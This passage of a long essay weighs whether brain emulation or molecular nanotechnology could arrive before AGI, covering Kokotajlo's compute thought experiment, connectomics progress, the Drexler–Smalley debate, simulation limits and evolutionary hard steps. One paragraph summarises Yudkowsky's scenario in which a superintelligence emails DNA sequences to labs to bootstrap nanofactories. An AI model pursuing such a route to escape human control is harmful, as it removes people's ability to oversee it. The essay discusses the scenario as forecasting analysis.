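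In the imaginary world, each simulation uses a million times more computation, and the program tries 1,000 variations of a design in each of 1,000 generations. Together these account for the trillionfold increase in computation. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the results would be transformative, but suggested they might include designs for nanomachines, or weapons of mass destruction that small groups could build. Skunkworks could therefore be transformative without being AGI.

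A million times more computation typically makes a three-dimensional fluid simulation only about 32 times finer. Doubling the detail takes eight times as many cells and twice as many time steps, so it needs 16 times the computation. The extra computation could still matter a great deal for a rocket engine, and more for molecules, where the laws are well known and the difficulty is mostly in solving the equations. But a commenter who had worked in aerospace said that many of his problems, such as how fuel sloshes in a tank in zero gravity, were limited by a lack of good experimental data, which a faster computer doesn't provide.

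### Objections to the 90 per cent

A reviewer of *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* found the projects much less convincing than the question, because "they describe inputs, not outcomes". Kokotajlo lists enormous amounts of computation and leaves readers to assume that something remarkable will result. The reviewer thought Skunkworks added little beyond the claim that faster computers would help with engineering simulations. Amp's search would fit within GPT-3's budget if it used 1,600 bureaucracies over 1,600 generations, with each bureaucracy making 10,000 calls. Nobody had tried this, and nobody could explain why 1,600 generations would be too few or why 50,000 would be enough.

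Kokotajlo largely accepted this. He had wanted to isolate the disagreement that mattered most for forecasts, and hoped that critics would explain why particular designs would fail. He had also been reluctant to publish a persuasive case for specific AGI designs. For the same reason he chose a trillion, though he thought a million, but not a thousand, would have made much the same point.

After talking with people who gave lower answers, he listed ways the extra computation could fail and reduced his own answer from 90 to 80 per cent.

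Language models had improved steadily as they grew, but that trend might level off, and Amp and OmegaStar would then probably fail. Kokotajlo gave a 15 per cent chance that both would fail this way and a 30 per cent chance that the other three projects would then fail too, or about 5 per cent overall. He gave another 10 per cent to the possibility that long-term skills always need long-term practice, in which case a trillionfold increase in computation would produce excellent chatbots but nothing transformative. All five projects would fail for this reason only if the need for practice were close to a law of learning that held even for simulated evolution. He gave the last 5 per cent to surprises, such as a mental structure so rare that not even Crystal Nights could find it.

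The first of these figures is probably too low. Multiplying 15 by 30 per cent assumes that the failure of the first two projects would not make the others much less likely to work. But if brain-sized networks trained on nearly everything people have recorded did not become generally intelligent, we would have reason to doubt that brain-sized networks found by another kind of search would. If the 30 per cent were 70, the chance of failure from this cause would double to about 10 per cent, and his answer would fall to about 75 per cent, still well above Cotra's 50.

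A shortage of data is a more general worry, which Kokotajlo mentions only among the surprises. The Compute Fairy provides computers but not brain scans, fuel tank experiments or extra recordings of human life. OmegaStar and Crystal Nights are least affected, because games and simulated worlds generate their own data. Amp needs 10^17 data points. Neuromorph would use search to make up for missing knowledge of the brain, and nobody knows how much search that would take.

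### Hanson's argument that emulation comes first

Copying a brain accurately would avoid the search. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* (2016) that brain emulation will probably arrive before AI that programmers design.

Hanson's argument starts from slow progress in software. He asked experienced AI researchers how far their specialities had advanced towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way, and most saw no acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Emulation requires scanners that can record a brain in fine detail, a good model of each type of brain cell, and enough cheap computing power. Nobody has to understand how the brain produces thought, just as a programmer can run an old game on a new computer by imitating the old machine's processor, without knowing how the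 game works. Hanson thought all three requirements could be met within about a century.

A working emulation of a skilled person would be AGI in the ordinary sense, and its owners could run as many copies as their computers could support. Emulated scientists could then look for the ideas AI still lacked. On this view, the world before AGI would have industrial brain scanning, a nearly complete account of how brain cells behave, and perhaps only modest AI software.

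The conclusion depends on the pace of AI software, and the researchers' estimates of that pace have proved too low. Language models now write programs, prove theorems and answer questions on almost every subject, which is much more progress than another 5 per cent of the distance to AGI in a decade. Hanson's order of events remains plausible mainly if one expects current methods to stall well short of AGI for decades.

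### What limits emulation now

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into recording what neurons do in a living brain, mapping how they connect, and building a computer model from both. Mapping has progressed fastest. Researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them through electron microscopes and trace each neuron from slice to slice.

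| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Best recordings of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | All, since 1986 | About half of them at once |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | All | Large parts of the brain, but deep neurons are hard to separate |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million at once |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | About 100 at once from one probe |

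The first complete map of a fly's brain was of a female. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced one of a male, and the map of the male's whole central nervous system contains 166,700 neurons. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm mapped to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

Checking the computer's tracing used to be the main expense. In the human sample, experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron, and a whole brain at that rate would take 300 billion hours. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that checking a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and that the whole map would take up to 17 years. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. They can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size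 and see the connections with ordinary light microscopes. They can also mark each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes it easier to follow, and AI programs do much of the checking.

A human brain is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's. Scanning a human brain with current electron microscopes would take one machine 190,000 years, according to the calculations in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Using faster light microscopes on swollen tissue might reduce this to 16,000 machine-years and about $4 billion. Nobody has yet combined the two methods at the necessary resolution.

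A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a model needs. Electron microscopes show where neurons touch, but reveal little about which chemicals pass between them, how strongly one neuron affects another, or how hormones and other signals change the whole system. Researchers could fill some of these gaps by recording living neurons, but light cannot reach deep into a large brain, and electrodes sample only a tiny part of it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record every neuron in a human brain individually. Researchers would instead have to learn from small animals how structure determines behaviour, then apply those rules to people.

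Experiments with flies suggest that wiring reveals more than one might expect. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons, using the connections in the map. They adjusted only one number, which set the strength of every synapse. The model still predicted which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walks, turns and grooms itself. But Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the simulated fly cannot form a memory, because nothing in the model changes the connections between its neurons. The best worm simulation can now crawl, but it has the same limitation.

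This matters more for a person than for a fly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that a human emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but could not learn a task or remember a conversation. The rules by which connections change are hard to find because the microscopes that show individual synapses destroy the tissue, so researchers cannot photograph the same synapse before and after an animal learns something. Sleep, stress, drugs and genes also affect memory, through chemical processes that current models leave out.

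Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. A team at Fudan University has simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, running 65 to 120 times slower than a real brain. The team had no wiring diagram of the brain, so it estimated the connections from scans far too coarse to show single cells. The simulation was a test of the computers and did not produce a mind. A more realistic emulation might need 10,000 to 40,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 to run at natural speed, mainly because the chips must hold the state of every synapse in memory. Several AI companies already own more than that.

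The uncertainty is still enormous because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 FLOP per second. At the upper end, even the 10^35 FLOP of Kokotajlo's thought experiment would run one emulation for little more than a day.

Some researchers hope to model the brain without its wiring diagram. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Such a model could learn to predict brain activity without reproducing the mechanisms behind it. It might then fail in situations unlike those in its training data, whereas an accurate emulation should respond as the brain would.

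Schons expects the first human emulation within the next few decades. Fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, and spending on the scale of the AI industry's could bring the date forward considerably, but most of that money is unlikely to move to emulation while AI is advancing quickly. If AGI comes first, it could take over the tracing and much of the modelling. Preparing and scanning the tissue would still take months, and researchers would want to test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the first human emulation would come at least six months after AGI, and more realistically over a year after.

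## The case that nanotechnology could come first

In Kokotajlo's thought experiment, a fairy makes computers a trillion times faster. Molecular nanotechnology might be a real way to make them much faster. Drexler introduced the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, a chapter by Drexler and two co-authors, quotes Autodesk co-founder John Walker, who thought molecular engineering could produce devices a thousand times faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient than those then in use. If such devices arrived before AGI, even people who think AGI needs enormous amounts of computation would have reason to expect AGI sooner.

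### Building with positioned molecules

Chemists usually make a substance by mixing ingredients in a liquid or a gas. The molecules collide at random, and the chemist picks conditions in which the useful reactions outnumber the others. In mechanosynthesis, Drexler's alternative, a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against one chosen spot. The molecule bonds there because it touches nothing else.

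*Engines of Creation* called these machines "assemblers" and described them making copies of themselves, which led many readers to picture swarms of tiny robots eating the world. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, complained that people had misread the idea and that the subject had become taboo. His later design is a factory that fits on a desk and could build another factory. Its smallest devices join molecules into tiny parts, conveyors carry these to larger devices that join them into bigger parts, and so on. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, the factory would make a one-kilogram product in about an hour, through ten stages of assembly.

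The speed comes from small size. An arm fifty million times shorter than a human one, with its tip moving at the same speed, can go back and forth fifty million times as often. Drexler, quoted in the same survey, wrote that a million movements per second at that scale is as sluggish as a person moving an arm about once a minute.

A rough calculation shows why so many arms would be needed. A kilogram of diamond contains 5 × 10^25 atoms. One arm that placed a million atoms a second would need over a trillion years to build it. Finishing in 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours, would take 5 × 10^15 arms. Freitas and Merkle say that thousands of arms could fit in a cubic micron, so all of them would occupy less than five cubic centimetres.

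A book review on Slashdot reproduces Drexler's summary of what he thought was physically possible and practically achievable:

| Capability | Drexler's figure |
|---|---|
| Precision in positioning a molecule | About 0.1 nanometres, less than the length of a carbon–carbon bond |
| Speed of one device | Over a million operations per second |
| Time for a production system to double itself | Under 10,000 seconds |
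| Efficiency of a computer | 10^16 instructions per second per watt |
| Speed of a compact parallel computer | 10^21 instructions per second |
| Heat that cooling can remove from a cubic centimetre | About 100,000 watts |

### What a nanocomputer could do with a power station

Drexler's computer is mechanical, with tiny knobbed rods that slide past one another at right angles. *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, also by Freitas, explains that the position of one rod determines whether the next can move, which is enough to build any logic circuit. Drexler expected electronic versions to be faster, but the behaviour of sliding rods was easier to calculate.

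At his efficiency figure, one joule is enough for 10^16 instructions. The table shows how long different power supplies would take to provide the energy for the two largest totals in this debate, 10^35 operations (Kokotajlo's thought experiment) and 10^41 (the evolution anchor). It counts one instruction as one FLOP and leaves out the energy for cooling, memory and moving data between machines, so the real times would be longer.

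| Power supply | 10^35 operations | 10^41 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt, enough for several hundred homes | 320,000 years | 320 billion years |
| 1 gigawatt, a large power station | 320 years | 320 million years |
| 3.5 terawatts, roughly the world's electricity | 33 days | 90,000 years |
| 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth | 2 hours | 250 years |

So a modest power supply would be far too small. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* reports Merkle's suggestion that nearly reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could cut the energy for each instruction at least a hundredfold. A power station could then supply enough energy for 10^35 operations in about three years, but 10^41 would still take three million years.

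A computer with Drexler's efficiency could meet smaller compute requirements in days. Running on one megawatt, it would take a day and a half to match Nesov's estimate of the computation used in the largest training run of 2026. Running on one gigawatt, it would supply the 10^31 FLOP of Cotra's short-horizon anchor in twelve days, and Drexler's cooling figure implies that this larger machine would take up about ten litres.

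The efficiency advantage of nanocomputers over conventional chips has also shrunk. Desktop processors in 1992 performed roughly 10^7 instructions per second per watt, so Drexler was promising a billionfold improvement in efficiency. An H100 chip performs about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second on 700 watts, which reduces the improvement to a still large factor of about 3,500. Performing 10^35 FLOP on H100 chips would take as much electricity as the world uses in three centuries. If AGI needs that much physical computation, chips will have to become far more efficient, whether or not nanofactories make them.

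### Why people cared which came first

Drexler expected nanotechnology and AI to help each other. Assemblers would build better computers and better instruments for studying the brain, and automated engineering would help people design assemblers.

*Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises his concern that with more hardware, people need less understanding to build machine intelligence and are more likely to use brute force. Yudkowsky had a similar concern, arguing that extra computing power makes AI easier to build but gives no obvious help in making it safe. If nanocomputers came first, people might therefore use evolution or search to produce an AI that nobody understood.

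Nanotechnology would also be dangerous in itself. Drexler warned of its military uses and wrote that in a competitive world, failing to develop it would amount to unilateral disarmament. Bostrom concluded that it would be better for superintelligence to come first, because superintelligence could help people handle the dangers of nanotechnology if they got it right, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

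In Yudkowsky's best-known scenario, AI comes first and then invents nanotechnology. A superintelligence works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and has someone mix the proteins. The mixture forms a crude molecular factory, which builds a better one, and after another round or two the AI has machines made of diamond-like material.

A commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out a possible deadlock. If inventing nanotechnology takes far more computation than exists today, the first AI cannot do it without the computers that nanotechnology would supply. Even if it does take that much, the two technologies could help each other in smaller steps, with slightly better AI designing slightly better chips, as already happens without nanofactories.

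### Smalley's fingers

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters that he and Drexler exchanged.

Smalley had two objections, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". A chemical reaction involves many atoms around the place where a bond forms. An assembler would need many fingers to control them all, and since fingers are also made of atoms, they would not all fit. The fingers would also bond to whatever they held and be unable to let go.

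Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, in which bonds already hold each atom in place. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines of living cells, also work without fingers.

Smalley then changed his objection. He said that enzymes do precise chemistry but work only in water, and that biology cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. He asked what would replace the enzyme if Drexler's machines worked in a vacuum. Pushing two molecules together usually causes a reaction, he argued, but mostly the wrong one, because the right one requires the atoms to move along a particular path through a space of many dimensions. He thought the list of reactions that worked reliably was probably very short.

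Drexler answered that a machine can do much of what an enzyme does by controlling where molecules are. It can line up two molecules in the best orientation and hold them there while they vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second. It also keeps them away from everything else they might react with. If a reaction still gives the wrong product, the designer chooses a different reaction.

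Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, and Smalley was too strict about water. A review three years later noted that enzymes can work well outside the conditions of a living cell, and that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. But Smalley's last question was a good one, because a nanofactory needs a set of reactions that work almost every time and can together build all its parts. Neither man could settle by argument whether such a set exists.

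### The 2006 review

The review was the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a report for the US Congress. Congress had asked whether molecular self-assembly, in which parts drift together and stick without guidance, could be used to make materials and devices. The committee found that it was already being used this way, and chose to examine Drexler's more ambitious proposals as well.

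Self-assembly alone cannot make very complicated things because it has no way to correct mistakes. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of joining wrongly, a device with ten thousand parts will be perfect 99 per cent of the time, but a device with ten million will be perfect only about once in 22,000 attempts. Factories and cells avoid this problem by checking and sorting parts between stages, as Drexler's design would.

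The committee found no error in his physics. It said his calculations used accepted science but described devices that nobody could yet build, and it compared them to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions such systems could carry out, or their speed, error rate and efficiency. Computer modelling can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee recommended funding researchers who could test the theory experimentally.

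Tsiolkovsky was right about rockets, so the comparison with him is more favorable than it sounds. But the first satellite launched 54 years after his paper.

### What happened when people tried diamond

Freitas and Merkle had already started a similar effort, the Nanofactory Collaboration, in the early 2000s. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to build complex structures, run many tools in parallel and then assemble a nanofactory. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030. A computational physicist who writes as titotal investigated what became of the plan in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023).

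Nearly all its output was theoretical. One typical paper studied a tool for putting a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool is a small carbon cage with two germanium atoms at its tip that hold the pair. To release the pair, the tool's bonds to it have to break while the pair stays bonded to the surface. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall, then ripping your hand away.

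In the calculations, the carbon attached readily to the surface, releasing about 3 electronvolts (a typical carbon–carbon bond has an energy of 3 to 4). Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts if the carbon stayed behind, and less if the carbon came off with the tool. In simulations, the tool failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five with a germanium tip, and every time with a silicon one. Two tools that touched would also fuse, or one would tear hydrogen off the other and become useless.

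In a later paper, the collaboration used a more advanced simulation and found that the germanium tool worked every time. titotal found this hard to believe, because it meant the system always ended in the higher-energy state. A commenter on LessWrong replied that the earlier paper had probably neglected vibrations, and that including them may change which state is favoured. So the theorists disagreed about the first step, and only an experiment could settle it.

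Only one experimental team joined the project, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. He had criticized Drexler's ideas but thought they were worth testing. The work began in 2008. After ten months of working on diamond, his team had a few blurred images of the surface and had not tried to place any carbon.

Diamond was difficult to work with for mundane reasons. These experiments use an atomic force microscope, which probes a surface with a very sharp tip. On silicon, a researcher can repair a damaged tip by pushing it gently into the surface, and can prepare a clean, flat sample by heating it with an electric current. Diamond is too hard for repairing tips this way, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. Good diamond surfaces also took much more work to prepare. The team changed to silicon and used mechanical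 force to flip a pair of atoms back and forth like a switch.

This failure involved one small, underfunded project and one difficult material, so it tells us little about whether nanofactories are possible. It is better evidence about how long they might take. The theorists had spent years comparing tools for the job, but their calculations did not reveal that nobody would be able to check whether it had been done.

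### Can simulation replace the laboratory?

If people or AI systems could design a nanofactory entirely by computer, a large increase in computing power might produce one quickly, much as Kokotajlo hoped his Skunkworks project would. More computation would help much less if every step needed laboratory work.

Molecules are hard to simulate because every electron affects all the others. An exact calculation has to consider every way of distributing the electrons among the available orbitals, each of which can hold two. With 10 electrons and 20 orbitals, there are about 240 million arrangements. Doubling both numbers gives 7 × 10^17, three billion times as many. Chemists therefore use approximations, and those that need less computation are generally less accurate.

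| Method | Growth in cost | Cost of doubling the system | What a trillion times more computation buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | Exponential | About 3 billion times, starting from 10 electrons | 22 electrons instead of 10 |
| Coupled cluster, the usual standard of accuracy for small molecules | Seventh power of size | 128 times | A system about 50 times as large |
| Density functional theory, which works from the overall density of electrons | Third power of size | 8 times | A system 10,000 times as large |

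These are the textbook versions, and shortcuts exist for large molecules whose distant parts hardly affect one another. Even so, the table shows why Kokotajlo's trillionfold increase would transform approximate chemistry calculations but barely help exact ones.

How much accuracy a designer needs depends on the design. At room temperature, the rate of a reaction changes by a factor of e for every 0.026 electronvolts in the height of its energy barrier. An error of 0.2 electronvolts, which is common for density functional theory, therefore makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of more than two thousand. That would ruin a design in which the right reaction is only slightly faster than the wrong one. But if the wrong reaction's barrier is a full electronvolt higher than the right one's, the wrong reaction should happen only about once in 10^17 attempts. If the calculation is off by 0.2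 electronvolts, that becomes once in 3 × 10^13, which is still excellent. Drexler looked for designs with wide margins like this. They may be hard to find, because with the germanium tool the wrong outcome needed less energy than the right one.

The length of time to be simulated is also a problem. Simulations that follow the atoms advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating one operation of a device that runs at Drexler's million operations per second would take about a billion steps.

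Machine learning can avoid much of this computation. Researchers calculate the energies of many arrangements of atoms with density functional theory, then train a neural network to predict the results. The network is thousands of times faster, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. Such methods have advanced a good deal since 2023, when titotal expected them to speed up only some calculations somewhat. In 2025 Meta and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released a training set of over 100 million calculations, on systems of up to 350 atoms, which took about six billion hours of processor time. In the same year, Microsoft researchers used more accurate data to train a replacement for the part of density functional theory that causes most of its errors, and came close to laboratory accuracy for the energies of small molecules.

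These networks fail most often on arrangements of atoms unlike their training examples. Bowen Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that several general-purpose models systematically underestimated how steeply energy rises as atoms move away from their resting places, because the training data consisted mostly of atoms near those places. Mechanosynthesis forces atoms through such unfamiliar arrangements, with stretched bonds and highly reactive tips. More computing power can fix this weakness by supplying calculations of those arrangements to train on. But a network trained on density functional theory will still reproduce that theory's errors.

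Protein structure prediction is the best precedent for optimists. People once expected that predicting a protein's shape would require an enormous physical simulation, but DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem in 2020 by learning from known structures. Laboratories had spent half a century determining those structures, and a public database held well over 100,000 of them. Nobody has a comparable collection of results from mechanosynthesis, and Moriarty's ten months of work on diamond would have added almost nothing to one.

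The more lasting reason to need a laboratory is that even a perfect simulation describes only the atoms someone puts into it. It can't reveal that a sample is contaminated or that the tip has a different shape from the one in the model.

Kokotajlo and titotal argued about this in the comments on titotal's essay. Kokotajlo thought the failures of human researchers were irrelevant, and asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He gave an 80 per cent chance that a diamond-like nanofactory is physically possible, and a 95 per cent chance that a nanofactory of some kind is. He "wildly" guessed a 50 per cent chance that the superintelligences would build one, but only 5 per cent that it would be diamond-like. He wasn't sure whether a lack of experimental data or of computing power would slow them more.

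titotal put the chance that the diamond version is possible at 10 per cent or less, because a single unworkable step would be enough to sink it. He agreed that something more impressive than bacteria is very probably possible in some material, but expected laboratory work to be the limit. If the AIs relied on human technicians, they would work at a human pace, and if they wanted an automated laboratory, people would first have to spend years building it. Kokotajlo replied that people who only had to follow instructions would work much faster than scientists do now, and that a specialised laboratory might take a year or two. Their disagreement is mostly about how many rounds of experiment the job needs, which nobody knows. A hundred rounds of a week each would take two years, and ten thousand would take two centuries unless many could run side by side.

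Another commenter noted that Drexler's machines are reliable because they are stiff. Machines made of other, softer materials would jostle about, make more mistakes, and need the kind of repair and recycling that cells have. The result might resemble improved biology more than a factory.

### What people can build now

Researchers have moved single atoms since 1990, when an IBM team spelled the company's name in xenon atoms. In most of this work, they slide atoms across a surface. Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, and that routinely picking up an atom and putting it down again is much harder than pushing it.

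The most practical use of placing single atoms is in quantum computing. Researchers cover silicon with a single layer of hydrogen, remove chosen hydrogen atoms with the tip of a microscope and let phosphorus atoms settle in the gaps. The National Research Council described the first such placement of single atoms, in 2004. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported a processor with 11 quantum bits, made from phosphorus atoms it had positioned this way. The method is precise but slow, and the tip only removes the hydrogen. The phosphorus then bonds to the silicon through a chemical reaction.

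Work on mechanosynthesis has also resumed. In 2025 researchers at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported a way to deal with the unknown shape of the microscope's tip. They fixed specially designed molecules to a silicon surface and used them to image the tip, then to pull hydrogen atoms off it repeatedly. This is positional chemistry, and it addresses one of the problems that held up Moriarty's team. However, a nanofactory would have to add trillions of atoms, whereas this method removes them one at a time.

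DNA is easier to work with because it assembles itself. In DNA origami, hundreds of short strands fold a long one into a shape the designer has chosen. Researchers have made boxes, flasks and a device that attacked tumours in mice, and in 2018 a team in Munich built a DNA arm that electric fields could swing. These structures are soft and usually need salty water, so they are far from Drexler's stiff machinery. But he expected something like them to come first, as tools for building the next generation of machines.

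Protein design has advanced most. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold. In 2025 Baker's group reported enzymes, designed from scratch with the help of AI, that carry out a multi-step reaction. Designers still make and test many candidates to find a few that work, but the first step in Yudkowsky's scenario, which sounded fanciful when he proposed it, is now ordinary laboratory practice. The next step is to make proteins build something that isn't biological. titotal doubts they would help much with that, because a protein robot holding a diamond tool would still have to stop two such tools from sticking together.

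### When it might arrive

Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, by Drexler and his co-authors, gives the safest forecast, which is that no one knows when molecular machines will be built. We can use the laws of physics to work out how such a machine would behave, but not how long people will take to build it.

Most of the dates people predicted for nanotechnology were too early. According to Yudkowsky, Drexler's rough estimate in 1995 was 2015, and Yudkowsky's own guess in 1999 was no later than 2010. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. The National Research Council calculated in 2006 that if the smallest features in mass-produced chips kept halving every five years, they would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years. It did not present this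 as a forecast for nanofactories.

Sceptics expect a much longer wait. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson guessed that the field had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in 27 years, with no noticeable acceleration, and had one to three centuries to go, though his figures strictly give 60 to 240 years. In 2023, titotal guessed that the technology would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it happens at all. That rate is low. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found that academics gave the goal itself little explicit attention, although related fields such as DNA nanotechnology were active. A large, well-funded programme might therefore go faster than either estimate.

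Whether nanotechnology comes before AGI depends at least as much on progress in AI as on progress in nanotechnology. Hanson's method gave two to four centuries for AI that programmers design, which would leave plenty of time for nanofactories to arrive first. At the pace AI has advanced since then, nanotechnology would need a breakthrough soon to come first. If AI stalls for many decades, because it needs a lucky design or an idea nobody has, the order Drexler expected becomes plausible again, and AGI researchers might then have the computers he described to help them.

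## Evidence on how hard brains were to evolve

If AI stalled because it needed a lucky design, nanotechnology would have time to arrive first. We cannot tell from Carter's argument whether human intelligence depended on a lucky design, because humans could have appeared just as late if the origin of life were the only improbable event. To judge how hard AI is, we need to know which evolutionary steps were improbable and whether an engineer has to repeat them. Abilities that evolved more than once and the dates of the major steps both provide useful evidence.

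### Clever animals on distant branches

Convergent evolution, in which distantly related species evolve the same ability separately, is good evidence that the ability was fairly easy to evolve. Observers will always find that their own ancestors evolved whatever observers need, however unlikely it was, but nothing guarantees that a distant relative evolved it too. If an ability depends on an event that happens once in a trillion years on average, the chance of a second case within half a billion years is about one in 2,000. If the average wait is only half a billion years, the chance is 63 per cent. Finding a second case therefore favours the shorter wait by more than a thousand to one.

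Shulman and Bostrom give three examples of clever animals on separate branches from ours.

| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual signals, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, hiding food and deceiving thieves |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, recognising themselves in mirrors |

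One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without any training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The worm-like ancestor that crows and humans share with octopuses had only a very simple nervous system, so tool use evolved independently at least twice from that starting point, probably without extraordinary luck.

Crows are weaker evidence if the ancestor they share with us already had the important brain circuits. Anatomists have argued about this for more than a century, because birds lack the layered cortex of mammals and pack many of their neurons into clusters instead. In a February 2025 paper in *Science*, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues tracked how sensory circuits form in the embryos of chicks, geckos and mice. The finished circuits do similar jobs in birds and mammals, but their neurons form at different times and in different parts of the brain, and follow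 different patterns of gene activity. The team concluded that the two groups probably evolved these circuits separately.

In the same issue, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues compared cell types in the chicken's forebrain with those of mice and reptiles. All three share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons. Many of the bird's excitatory neurons, which activate others, have diverged, though some still resemble cells in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. So birds and mammals seem to have started with many of the same parts and assembled them differently. This strengthens the case that complex circuits are easy to evolve once the parts exist, but it doesn't show that the parts themselves were easy to evolve.

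### What convergence can hide

Octopuses, flies and people have very different eyes, but all of them rely on light-sensitive proteins called opsins and on regulatory genes such as PAX6, which their common ancestor, an early worm, already had. Their eyes therefore did not evolve entirely independently, though biologists often cite them as an example of convergence. An equally obscure feature of that worm may have made later brains possible, and it could have been extremely improbable.

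Shulman and Bostrom doubt that AI designers need to worry about other kinds of shared luck, such as Earth's geology or a lack of meteor impacts. They are less sure about neurons. Computer models of single neurons predict their behaviour well, but might still lack a subtle but important feature.

Animal intelligence, including that of crows and octopuses, may not scale to the human level, just as the methods behind chess programs did not lead to general AI. No other living species has reached the human level.

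The lack of a second human-level species is weaker evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve than it seems, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans did this by taking over the niche. Researchers still debate whether our ancestors drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Even if they did, Neanderthals would be a poor second example of human-level intelligence evolving, since they shared nearly all of our evolutionary history.

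Mills and colleagues also point out that tool use, problem solving, social learning and communication all appear in other animals, so the human version may differ only in degree. But a combination can be rare even if each of its parts is common. Watson (*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, 2025) sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, so he counts the human combination of abilities as an unlikely step.

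### What the dates rule out

The hard-step model allows at most about one hard step in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, so language, planning and advanced toolmaking could not each have required a separate hard step.

This limit assumes that evolution keeps its gains. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall found that if catastrophes set back complex life more than simple life, hard steps will cluster closer to the present. The growth in complexity over the past 500 million years could then include hard steps that biologists have overlooked. Several hard steps since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees would still be surprising, but less so than in the basic model.

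The dates are also modest evidence that the evolution of humans from early mammals was easy. Humans appeared about 100 million years after our last common ancestor with elephants, and Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. If this evolution required one hard step, the step could equally well have come at any time in those 1.1 billion years, so the chance of it coming in the first 100 million was only 9 per cent. If there was no hard step and the process normally takes 100 million years or less, humans were about ten times as likely to appear this early.

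That factor is probably too high. Shulman and Bostrom treat a billion years as an upper limit, especially for large animals. If large animals had only 300 million years left, the factor would fall from about ten to four. A smooth path might also normally take much longer than 100 million years, in which case the early date would be weaker evidence for it, or no evidence at all.

### The dead end that dates cannot reveal

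Neither the dates nor convergence can rule out Shulman and Bostrom's dead-end scenario, in which the first nervous system to spread shuts out all others and only a rare design can lead to a human-level brain. If a planet happened to get that design, several kinds of clever animal would all inherit it, so the separate evolution of their intelligence would not show how unlikely the design was.

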